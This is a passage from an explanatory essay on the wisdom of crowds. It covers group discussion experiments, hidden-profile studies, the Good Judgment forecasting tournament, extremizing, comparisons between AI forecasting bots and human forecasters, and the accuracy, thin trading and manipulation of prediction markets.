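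The discussions must have produced something better than the mean of each group's estimates, because keeping the groups separate can't explain this result by itself. If each group of five had settled on its members' mean, averaging the groups would have given the same figure as averaging all the members. Averaging thousands of people also removes almost all random error, so the discussions probably reduced the bias that most people shared. When people explain how they reached a number, they can expose a bad method or a wild guess that the number alone wouldn't reveal.

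Keeping the groups separate still helps, because a group whose discussion leads it to a bad answer distorts only one of the figures in the average. In terms of the variance formula, discussion makes errors within a group more correlated but leaves errors in different groups fairly independent.

The experiments on estimates can therefore all be right. When people see only each other's numbers, they converge faster than the group becomes accurate. The average improves somewhat if accurate people stick to their estimates and nobody dominates, and it can improve much more if people give reasons and discuss in separate small groups. The evidence for this larger improvement is the narrowest. Navajas and colleagues note that they used general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group's choice is correct, and participants who had no reason to vote strategically. They also compared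 the small groups with a crowd, not with the crowd's best members.

### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion ought to be most valuable when each member knows something that the others don't. Psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile, which researchers have since adapted for AI models. The experimenter divides the facts so that each member's share points to the wrong option, while all the facts together point to the right one. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, and every strength counts equally:

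| | Strengths of candidate A | Strengths of candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to each member | 2, different for each member | 4, the same for all |
| Known to the group as a whole | 6 | 4 |

If every member arrives preferring option B when option A is better, the group will choose B whether it votes or follows its most confident member. Because nobody starts out preferring A, a group that chooses A after discussion has outperformed its best member.

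Groups usually fail to find the best option in a hidden profile. In the first such experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. More than four in five groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the facts, but fewer than one in five did when the experimenters had split the facts into a hidden profile. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information.

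Lu and colleagues also found that groups talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. Stasser and Titus pointed out that probability explains much of this. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of three, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% of the time. In a group of ten, a fact everyone knows would come up 97% of the time, while a fact only one person knows would still come up 30% of the time.

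In the example with two candidates, each member starts out knowing two of A's strengths and could learn four more from the others. If each of those four has a 30% chance of coming up, the member hears 1.2 of them on average. The member then knows an average of 3.2 strengths for A and four for B, so a typical member still prefers B after the meeting. For A to come out ahead on average, each of those strengths would need a more than 50% chance of coming up.

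The problem arises in this calculation even though nobody is hiding anything, and people's habits make it worse. People tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer, and here everyone prefers B. They also nod at facts they recognise, while a fact that only one person knows may sound doubtful to the others. When everyone favours the same candidate, there seems to be little reason to keep talking.

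Facts that many members know would have more influence even if the discussion were balanced. Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie showed in 1993 that a fact affects a group's judgment more when more members know it beforehand, largely because it has shaped their individual opinions. The group then combines those opinions, much as it would in a vote, so a fact that several members knew counts several times.

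Telling members to share more may therefore not be enough, but disagreement seems to help. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a hidden profile with four job candidates to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference rarely found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when none of them preferred the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. Groups did better still when one member favoured the best candidate from the start.

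## Forecasting teams

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament on world events. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, so participants had time to look things up, argue and change their minds.

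The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament. The official benchmark was the simple average of a control group's forecasts. According to *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat that average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These are large margins over a crowd, but they don't measure how the project compared with its own best forecaster.

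### The procedure

The project's method combined discussion, selection and averaging:

1. Recruit people with at least a bachelor's degree and give them about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 participants.
2. Train them for about 45 minutes. The better of two courses taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to beware of overconfidence.
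3. Put them in online teams of up to 25 (later 15), where they share news and criticise each other's reasoning. Each member still submits a separate forecast.
4. After a year, move the top 2% into teams of their own. The project called these people superforecasters.
5. Average the forecasts, giving more weight to some forecasters than others, partly on past accuracy, and more weight to recent forecasts.
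6. Extremize the average, which usually means moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

Recency matters because people rarely updated their forecasts. In the first year they averaged only 1.5 forecasts per question, so on a typical day many of the forecasts on the site must have been weeks old. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

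### Training and teamwork

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conditions to measure the effects of training and teamwork. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts during a question's life. Lower scores are better, and on the doubled scale the tournament used, answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

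| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. The first year's figures were similar, at 10%, 18% and 25%. The training took only 45 minutes, and its benefit lasted the whole season.

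The first year also included people who worked alone but saw how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. They did better than people who worked alone without this information and worse than people in teams. This fits the experiments on estimates, where exchanging reasons seemed to help more than exchanging numbers. Team members who commented more tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Teams also received extra instruction in explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism, so the benefit did not come from conversation alone.

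All these scores, including those in the team rows, belong to individual forecasters. They show that the average person became more accurate after joining a team, but not how accurate a team's combined forecast was or whether it beat the team's best member. The paper makes no comparisons with the best individual.

Teams sometimes did worse than people working alone. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20%, roughly how often such events had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. This one result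 is little evidence against teams, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

### Superforecasters

The first 60 superforecasters were the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental conditions. They worked in five teams of 12, each a select crowd whose members could also talk to each other. In the middle two weeks, their error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams.

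Part of their lead came from calibration, but Mellers and colleagues attribute much of it to resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen. In the earlier rain example it is 0.21, and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. One has a resolution of 0 and the other 0.12, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores of 0.21 and 0.09.

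It is hard to say how much of the superforecasters' success came from working together. The project had no comparable group of top forecasters working alone, so the benefit of selecting good people can't be separated from the benefit of grouping them. The superforecasters also worked much harder than ordinary teams, making 7.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.6 and answering 95 questions instead of 61.

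Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the top 60 slipped back towards the average in the second year, which they should have done if luck had produced the first year's rankings. However, the benefits of the new teams could have hidden some slippage. Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, when pure luck would keep about 2%. A year's record was therefore much more informative here than in the surveys of professional economists, perhaps because the tournament had more questions and a far wider range of ability.

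### Extremizing

Averaging leaves a problem that has nothing to do with anyone's skill. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n flips, of which h landed heads, the probability that the next flip lands heads is:

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

A forecaster who has seen one flip land heads should put the chance of heads at 2/3, and so should a second forecaster who has seen a different flip land heads. Between them they have seen two heads, so the right answer is 3/4. Their average is still 2/3, which is too cautious even though both reasoned perfectly.

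| What the two forecasters know | Each says | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each saw a different flip land heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Both saw the same flip land heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Each saw a different flip land heads, and they told each other | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

With more people, the average falls further short. If ten people each see a different flip and seven of the flips land heads, seven people say 2/3 and three say 1/3. The average is 57%, but the right answer is 8/12, or 67%. When n people each see a different flip, the right answer is 3n/(n + 2) times as far from one half as the average is. That factor is 1.5 for two people and 2.5 for ten, and it never exceeds 3.

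Statisticians use a more flexible rule for real forecasters, whose evidence can't be counted like coin flips. They convert the average to odds, raise the odds to some power a, and convert the result back to a probability. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. They choose the value of a that would have worked best on past questions. In 2014, Jonathan Baron, Lyle Ungar and others on the project gave a second reason for the adjustment. When an event is nearly certain, random errors in the forecasts have more room to go down than up, so they pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this second problem but not the first.

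The first two rows of the table have identical forecasts but different right answers, so nobody can decide how far to extremize from the forecasts alone. In the third row, the team members have talked and already used each other's evidence, so pushing their average beyond 3/4 would count the same flips twice. Tetlock and Gardner report that extremizing helped ordinary crowds considerably but did little for superforecaster teams, whose members shared a great deal of information. Extremizing is partly a substitute for discussion, so a group that has discussed a question well needs less of it.

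The rule can also move a forecast the wrong way, because it pushes away from 50% rather than from the starting probability. Suppose an event has a 5% chance before anyone looks into it, and two people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 10%. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct combined forecast is about 19%. Squaring the odds of their average forecast gives about 1%.

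Mellers and colleagues say the project's best algorithm used unequal weights, a discount for old forecasts and extremizing, but they leave measuring those steps to other papers. Their own paper gives evidence for training, teams and selection.

### Bias, information and noise

In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published a model for finding out why the project's methods worked. It assumes that an event happens if the total of many small signals is high enough. Forecasters pick up some of those signals (information), react to things unrelated to the outcome (noise), and may lean too high or too low on every question (bias). The model estimates information from how much forecasts vary with outcomes, noise from the variation unrelated to outcomes, and bias from the gap between the average forecast and how often the events happen.

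To see how each one affects a Brier score (on the ordinary scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.25), suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, given the evidence everyone has.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the common evidence correctly | Always 70% | 0.21 |
| Biased | Always 80% | 0.22 |
| Noisy | 60% or 80%, at random | 0.22 |
| Better informed | 50% for half the events and 90% for the rest, correctly | 0.17 |

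Averaging many noisy forecasters lowers the score to 0.21, while averaging many biased ones leaves it at 0.22. When people hold different information, the average uses only part of it, and discussion or extremizing can recover more.

Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed consistently to the gains from training, teamwork and selection. This was unexpected for training, which largely taught people to avoid biases. The finding also suggests a limit on what groups can add. Superforecasters are less noisy to begin with, so averaging their forecasts removes less noise, and a team of them may gain less over its best member than an ordinary crowd gains over its own.

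### Combined forecasts and their best contributors

Tetlock and Gardner give one comparison with the best individual. In the second year, the project's extremizing algorithm, which combined the volunteers' forecasts, beat all but one of about 2,800 volunteers. The exception was Doug Lorch, a retired programmer, who was identified as the most accurate only in hindsight.

Lorch must have had some luck to finish first out of 2,800, but it was not all luck, because Lorch had come fifth the year before. Still, four people had better records at the start of the second year, so the combined forecast was clearly a better choice at that point than any single forecaster.

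The online forecasting platform Metaculus has a longer record. Its "community prediction" is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, notes that this prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Like the epidemic ensembles, it is reliably near the top, though a few individuals may have beaten it in each period.

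### Professionals and bots

Metaculus also runs seasonal contests between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. In the summer of 2026, the professionals' combined forecast beat the ten best bots' combined forecast by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A gap of 0.26 is the difference between giving that outcome a 70.0% chance and a 69.8% chance.

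If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The result is therefore not evidence that either team was better, though it does not prove that they were equal. The bots had improved greatly in a year. In the second quarter of 2025, they trailed the professionals by 20 points, equivalent to giving a probability of 57% where the professionals gave 70%.

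A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to 62% against 70%. The team included the ten best bots, but the other 264 outvoted them. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which limits the effect of a few wild answers but not of a mediocre majority. Many of the bots were also similar. In the spring contest, more than 60 of the 173 were Metaculus's own, nearly all running the same prompt on different language models. Including more bots like these adds larger errors and little independent evidence.

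In the spring contest, Metaculus picked the ten bots by ranking all the bots on questions that the professionals never saw, then compared the teams on 99 others. This avoided the unfair advantage the selected team would have had if it had been picked on the comparison questions. Metaculus adopted this method in early 2025, so it very probably chose the summer team the same way. If so, the ten bots' lead over the full set of bots mostly reflects skill. However, the two sets of questions ran at the same time, so nobody could have named the winning ten at the start of the season.

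In the spring contest, the bot that ranked first on the separate questions scored −4.51 against the professionals by itself, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten, levelling off at about 50 bots. This suggests a strong group advantage over the best member picked on other questions, but Wilson warns that the differences among the smaller teams are too noisy to identify a best size.

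Individual professionals did better against the bots than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, and nine did in the spring. In the spring, the professionals averaged about 22.6 points a question when scored individually against the whole field, and the highest-placed bot averaged 20.5. But the combined forecasts were 1.25 points apart, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals.

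One plausible reason is that the professionals could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments before a question closed. They were like the forecasters who had told each other about their flips, so taking the median added less. This also means that the "individual" professionals were not working alone. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

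It is less clear whether bot teams should extremize, and bot makers disagreed about it in a survey after the spring contest. The ten best-placed respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Bots that share a model and search the same news may have seen mostly the same evidence, in which case their agreement is little more informative than one bot's answer.

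### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5.

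By July 2026 that lead had probably gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The institute considered the result parity rather than victory because the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much.

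Both scores in this comparison come from combining forecasts. The human score is for the superforecasters' median forecast, while Cassi's system searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. The results don't show whether Cassi's system beats the best model in it, or whether the superforecasters' median beats the best superforecaster.

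The human forecasts are also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, and asks whether the leading AI systems are partly repackaging market prices. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objection about working alone is still a good one, because the coin example shows that the median forecast of people who have not pooled their evidence can be less accurate than the forecast they would make as a team. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

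De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

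People and AI systems also make some of the same errors. According to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. A 5% forecast can be reasonable and still miss, but averaging human and AI forecasts would not remove a bias that both show every year.

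## Prediction markets

In prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts on future events, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it. Each forecaster's influence depends on how much money they bet, whereas in forecasting tournaments an organiser decides how much weight each forecaster gets. These markets have covered elections, company earnings and whether published studies will replicate. Two of the largest exchanges are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates.

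### From trades to a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it costs 60 cents. Someone who gives the event a 75% chance expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Someone who gives it a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents by taking the other side, which costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until nobody wants to trade more. People usually read a final price of 60 cents as a 60% probability.

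Traders who are right gain money, and with it influence over later prices. Suppose Ines and Max have $100 each and bet on a series of events. Ines gives every event an 80% chance, Max gives every event 40%, and both split all their money between "yes" and "no" in those proportions. (For people who trust their own probabilities, this split makes money grow fastest in the long run.) On the first event, $120 of the $200 is on "yes", so a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. If it happens, Ines has $133 and Max has $67, and the next contract costs 67 cents. After ten events, eight of which happened, Ines has about 97% of the money and the price is about 79 cents.

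A market that works like this can't fall far behind its best trader. Each event multiplies a trader's money by the probability the trader gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome. If 100 traders start with equal amounts, no trader's money can grow more than a hundredfold, because by then that trader owns everything. Over 1,000 events, the best trader's probabilities for the actual outcomes can therefore be at most about 0.5% higher than the market's on geometric average, which is the difference between 70.0% and 69.7%. Over 20 events the limit is 26%, or the difference between 70% and 56%. Simple averaging has no such guarantee, but the market is only guaranteed to nearly tie with the trader who turns out to be best, and only after many events.

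Real traders bet in other ways, and then the price need not be an average of their beliefs. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, credit the economist Charles Manski with making this point precise. If all traders have the same amount of money and put all of it on whichever side looks better to them, a price of 60 cents means that 60% of them think the event has more than a 60% chance of happening. Their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

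Trading can also combine separate pieces of evidence without extremizing. In the earlier coin example, two forecasters who had each seen a different flip land heads both said 67%, when the right answer was 75%. In a market, the first could buy until the price rose from 50 to 67 cents. The second could infer from the rise that the first had seen heads, and buy until the price reached 75 cents.

### What a market needs

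A prediction market needs at least some traders who know something that the price does not yet reflect. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) point out that people who bet on epidemics are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology. The market prices did worse than simple baseline forecasts, whereas the COVID-19 ensemble described earlier easily beat its own simple baseline.

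Informed traders also need someone to trade with. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that rational traders who start from the same assumptions would never trade. An offer to bet suggests that the other person knows something, so a rational trader turns it down. Real markets avoid this problem because many people bet for fun, out of loyalty or from overconfidence. In the models that Crane and Strumpf cite, these people make prices more accurate because informed traders can profit from betting against them.

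Prediction markets can sometimes work without real money. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, though real money helped with other kinds of events. Hypermind (2026), a forecasting platform, reports that it is about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi.

In real-money markets, traders have a reason to correct a price only if the expected return beats what they could earn elsewhere in the same time. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens a year from now costs 5 cents, and a trader knows that the true chance is only 2%. Buying the other side costs 95 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader has no reason to correct the price.

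Finally, traders must be able to tell what they are betting on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on Iran's Supreme Leader losing power that covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might include missing a meeting because of a stuck elevator. On Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. If the wording is vague enough, the price partly reflects traders' guesses about that decision.

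### Markets against polls of forecasters

The cleanest comparison comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to "prediction polls", in which they stated probabilities. The poll forecasters worked alone or in teams and competed on Brier scores, while the traders competed on earnings. Over two seasons, the groups forecast 261 events.

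In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls' forecasts were more accurate than market prices after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Forecasters were randomly assigned, so the market did not lose because it attracted worse ones. The experiment shows that a market isn't automatically the best way to use a given set of people. It doesn't show that asking people for forecasts is better than letting them trade, because the method that beat the market also included teamwork and three statistical adjustments.

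Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same people. They asked traders in one of the project's markets to state a probability before each order. With similar adjustments, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices, and the two combined were significantly more accurate than prices alone. The traders evidently knew things their trades had not fully conveyed, possibly because a trade shows only whether someone thinks the price is too low or too high and how much they will risk on it.

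Selected forecasters may do better than prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that the company's superforecasters beat Polymarket on central bank decisions, with 0.102 against 0.126 on one version of the score (lower is better), though the company sells those forecasts.

### A million resolved questions

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on accuracy. It covers about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold, in twelve subject areas and with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a particular probability happened about that often, even early on, when little information was available.

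Prediction markets systematically over- or underestimate in some "highly consequential areas", according to the published abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes approvingly in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of trades. *Crowds Believe in You* reports that online markets also overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. This may be because few people want to bet against someone else's success.

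As in the earlier rain example, though, calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. More than 73% of prediction-market outcomes resolve as "No", according to The Jerusalem Post. If exactly 73% did, a market that priced every contract at 27 cents would be perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also does not show that a market beats its best trader or a good model. If events priced at 30 cents happen 30% of the time, nobody can profit from a rule based only on prices, such as "always buy at 30". Someone who can tell which of those events will happen can still do much better than the market.

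Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes a similar objection to judging markets by calibration, and instead compares their Brier scores with those of baseline forecasts. The markets consistently beat every baseline except sports betting odds, which also come from a market. This is better evidence than calibration that prices contain information, although a baseline is easier to beat than the best available model.

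Comparisons with experts also need a good baseline. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that Polymarket's prices pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time one day before companies announced their earnings, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Traders were betting on whether a company would beat the analysts' forecasts. Large companies usually do, so someone who answered "yes" every time might also have scored well.

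### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Election markets can be compared with good statistical models. Crane and Strumpf scored the daily forecasts for the 2024 US presidential election using Brier scores, where lower is better. Kalshi, Polymarket and two other betting sources scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

This result is less decisive than it looks because it concerns a single event. Scores of 0.166 and 0.185 correspond to giving Donald Trump a 59% or 57% chance of winning, and a score of 0.25 to giving him 50%. Trump won, so the forecasters who had leaned towards him scored better. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so they hardly count as separate tests.

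In the November 2026 midterms, forecasters who leaned towards the Democrats did better. These final chances of a Democratic majority come from Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*:

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
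| *The Economist* (model) | about 93% | about 50% |

Democrats won both chambers. The markets finished behind two models and ahead of the rest. The epidemic ensembles also tended to finish near the top without always winning. Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, notes that its forecast of Senate control beat both markets on all 95 days from August. Those 95 forecasts were all of the same result, so they are far weaker evidence than forecasts of 95 elections would be.

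*The New York Times* compared forecasts for individual races, which provide many more outcomes, although a national swing still links them. Markets did no better than the election models for most of the campaign, according to Political Wire's summary, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They did better near election day, when the polls and models were out of date. Morris (2026), who owns the FiftyPlusOne model, agrees in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that markets led on individual races in the final days. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets also largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

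Prediction markets' advantage over poll-based models seems to be speed. A price can change within minutes of news, while a model doesn't reflect the news until the next poll. Months before an election, there is less fast-moving news for traders to use, and a good model can do as well as the markets or better.

Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). One of Kalshi's founders replied that an outcome with a 5% chance can still happen.

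The reply is fair but incomplete. Among 20 independent favourites at 95%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will lose, and the press will write about that one. Other favourites lost in 2026, including two at about 75%, and Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites surprises in Brazil and Serbia. A list of misses can't show whether the markets' odds are accurate, because it leaves out the favourites who won. Testing that requires knowing what share of all candidates at 95% lose. Wisconsin's polls had also suggested an easy win for Hong, so traders had probably relied on the same faulty information as everyone else.

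### Crowd or minority?

In a 2026 working paper, Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung argue that prediction market prices are accurate mostly because of a small minority of traders, rather than the wisdom of crowds, the usual explanation. They analysed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded about $13.8 billion on nearly 99,000 events between 2023 and 2025.

To separate skill from luck, the researchers simulated each trader's record 10,000 times. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the simulations randomized the directions of the trades and covered accounts with at least ten trades. A trader counted as skilled only if the real profit was too large for chance to explain. Only 12% of the biggest winners met this standard, The Jerusalem Post reports.

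This test isn't enough by itself, because the study classed only 3.1% of accounts as skilled, and 2.5% of pure guessers would pass if the cut-off were the top 2.5% of simulations. The researchers therefore checked the same traders on other events, where 44% of the skilled traders qualified as skilled again, far more than luck would produce. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on those events.

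Skilled traders and market makers (who make money by constantly offering to buy and sell) together held less than 3.5% of accounts but earned over 30% of the profits. Their trades predicted the next price movements and the final outcomes. The other accounts produced most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more cautious about attributing traders' profits to skill. In 588 million Polymarket trades, they found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, so some of their profit may be compensation for taking the other side of the trade. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, but this could be due to how traders enter and leave the sample.

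Crane and Strumpf's data from Kalshi support the idea that active traders set the price. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to how their home areas voted. The most active traders leaned towards Trump and had the highest returns, but Trump won the election, so anyone who leaned that way made money.

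The minority explanation seems right about who moves prices, but 3% of 1.72 million accounts is still more than 50,000 accounts. That is a very large group, and its members probably know about different subjects. They would also have little reason to trade without the money that other traders lose.

Persistent winners are also a sign that the market does not always beat its best traders. Someone who reliably profits from forecasting events must have been more accurate than the price when they traded. Their trades then move the price towards their view. It is harder to tell whether the final price beats the best trader, because exchanges record what people buy but not the probabilities they have in mind.

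### Thin trading

Markets with little money can produce poor forecasts. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts. The contracts drew under $250,000 in total. Kalshi's Brier score on them was 0.241, barely better than assigning every outcome a 50% chance, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192.

More money alone might not have made these markets more accurate. Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate, but such comparisons are hard to interpret because people may bet more on events that are harder to predict. Decker therefore looked for money that entered markets by chance. For example, suppose two people bet on opposite sides of an election, and one usually also bets on New York's weather and the other on basketball. Whoever wins will have more to spend on their usual subject. In the short run, these windfalls did not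 change prices or accuracy. A market that stays large for years might still attract better forecasters.

### Manipulation and copying

A trader who wants to mislead the public can push up a price, but it costs money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the true chance is 60%, and the manipulator raises the price to 80 cents. A bet against the event now costs 20 cents and is worth 40 on average, so anyone who knows the true chance can expect to double their money by buying it, which pushes the price back down. *Crowds Believe in You* reviews research that found manipulators can make prices more accurate by attracting informed traders.

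Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved prices at random in 817 markets and recorded the effects hourly. These faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities.

Some traders manipulate the event that a contract depends on. Certain Polymarket contracts depend on the price of bitcoin at a set moment. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes traders who pushed the price in their favour just before that moment, after which it fell back. The study estimated that this transferred about $1.28 million from ordinary users. More trading doesn't protect against this, because a bigger market makes influencing the outcome more profitable.

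Copying can mislead a market without anyone intending it. In the coin example, the second trader took the rise to 67 cents as evidence that the first had seen heads. If the first trader had seen nothing and bought out of enthusiasm, the second would still push the price to 75 cents when it should be 67. A third trader who sees both rises may push it higher.

Outside forecasters can copy the price too, so someone who repeats Polymarket's probabilities will match its accuracy without having any information of their own. One test for independent information is whether combining a forecaster's predictions with the price improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The statistician Nate Silver, whose Silver Bulletin model beat both markets on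 control of Congress in 2026, thinks election models shouldn't include market prices. If models used prices and traders followed the models, the two would agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

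## Wikipedia and scientific consensus

Everyone who trades in a prediction market works on the same question, but nearly everyone who contributes to Wikipedia or science works on only a small part of the whole. One person writes a paragraph or runs an experiment, others correct it weeks or years later, and the result can contain far more than any one contributor knows.

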